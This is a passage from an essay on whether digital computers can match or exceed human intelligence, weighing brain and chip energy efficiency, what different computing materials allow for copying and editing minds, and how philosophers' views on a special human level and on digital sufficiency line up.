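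Thagard is more persuasive about thresholds. An animal that gets slightly too little food dies, and people switch off a computer they can't afford to run. A large enough difference in efficiency can therefore determine which minds exist, even if physics permits all of them.

But the difference in energy efficiency between brains and electronics is not fixed. Thagard mentions TrueNorth, an IBM chip with a million artificial neurons, which performs 46 billion synaptic operations a second on 70 milliwatts. By one estimate, a brain's synapses receive about 10¹⁵ signals a second. At TrueNorth's efficiency, that many operations a second would need about 1,500 watts, which is nearly 90 times what a brain uses but less than many electric kettles use. The chip's neurons are much simpler than living ones, though, so 1,500 watts might not be enough to run a human mind.

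### Whether an AI has to be efficient

Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who argued in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity used. Krauss estimated that computers would become as efficient as brains after about 40 doublings in efficiency, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg replied that Krauss had assumed more computing than most estimates of the brain's capacity imply, and that efficiency was doubling about every 1.6 years, so 40 doublings would take 63 years.

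His more important reply is that an AI doesn't have to do things the way a brain does. A person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and their brain uses about 61,000 joules in that time. A computer can sort the list in microseconds. If a 100-watt computer took 100 microseconds, it would use a hundredth of a joule, about six million times less. The computer is more efficient at this task because it handles the items directly instead of through billions of neurons that evolved for other purposes.

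Nobody knows which tasks are like sorting. Sandberg thinks that the energy needed for human-like thinking might depend only on its higher-level steps and not on every nerve impulse, but says that we can't be sure until we understand intelligence. If he is right, the brain proves that thinking can use as little energy as it does, but doesn't show that a digital computer must use more.

A machine can also be inefficient and very capable. An airliner uses far more energy than a goose, but it is useful enough that people pay to fly on it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that draws 2 megawatts costs $200 an hour. A drug company would pay that if the machine designed better medicines than any human chemist.

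Energy would still limit how many such machines people could run. Copying a file takes almost no energy, but running ten million machines at 2 megawatts each would take 20 terawatts, about as much power as all of humanity used when Krauss was writing. Copying is therefore a much greater advantage for an AI that uses a few hundred watts than for one that needs its own cluster.

Chirimuuta's conclusion doesn't rule out machines of this sort. By "human-like" AI she means a system that has all of our abilities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates what the brain does. She says that artificial neural networks may already have, or may later develop, an "alien" form of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. Someone could accept her whole argument and still expect digital machines to achieve goals much better than people do. She would reply that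 such machines hadn't captured the essence of human intelligence, but they could surpass us by the behavioural definition without doing so.

### Comparing the materials

The table applies four of Bostrom's advantages to different materials. The entries for neurons rest mostly on what we know about brains.

| Material | Copied? | Sped up? | Enlarged? | Edited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital electronics | Yes, exactly | Yes, at a cost in energy | Yes, up to very high limits | Yes, though people understand few of a network's weights |
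| Analogue electronics | Roughly, with retraining if it relies on its own quirks | Probably | Probably, but how well large versions would learn is unknown | Partly; a new task may require different wiring |
| Cultured neurons | No known way; a new culture has to learn for itself | Very little | Somewhat, but the benefit is unknown | Slowly and imprecisely |
| Device using unknown physics | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

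The unknown process in the last row might turn out to be fast and easy to control, but it might also be impossible to copy. Standard quantum theory implies that no machine can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a device that stored its memories in such states would be mortal in a strict sense. If the device used quantum states only briefly and stored its memories as ordinary connection strengths, the theory would not prevent people from copying those memories.

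Engineers could also combine materials, for example by attaching an uncomputable oracle to an ordinary computer. They could then copy and edit everything except the oracle, and would only have to manufacture a new oracle for each copy. Such a machine might be nearly as easy to improve as a digital AI if the oracles were interchangeable. It would be much harder to improve if the uncomputable process took part in every step of its thinking.

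### Four combinations of views

The claim that digital computers suffice for intelligence does not imply that there is no special human point, or the other way round.

Most adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a digital computer can match them at it but not surpass them. If human intelligence as a whole were also at a maximum, a digital computer might reach it and go no further.

A level can be unremarkable and still be out of reach of a particular method. Tungsten melts at around 3,400°C. Nothing is special about that temperature, and much higher ones are possible, but no ordinary wood fire will reach it, however much wood you add. Similarly, intelligence might extend far beyond the human level even if no digital computer could reach that level.

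| | No special human point | A special human point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital computers suffice | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Deutsch, about what minds can understand |
| Digital computers do not suffice | Consistent, but hard to find a clear defender | Lucas, roughly |

Deutsch fits his place only in one respect, because his threshold concerns what minds can understand and not how fast they think.

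Lucas fits less well. Chalmers describes him as arguing that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. On that view, the human mind is a level machines can't fully reach, which is slightly different from a level at which they must stop. Lucas also allowed for exceptions.

Penrose denies that digital computers suffice, but he could also consistently expect some other device to surpass us. No one clearly defends this combination of views.

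The two claims are logically separate, but whether one is true affects how much the other matters in practice. If a digital computer can match a person, its owners could run a thousand copies at ten times human speed. The copies together would achieve far more than any one person, even if none of them had a better idea than a person could have. If digital computers can't match people, then even if the human level isn't special, that would mean only that greater intelligence is possible. Someone would still have to find a material that can produce it, and then a way to improve the first machine that works.
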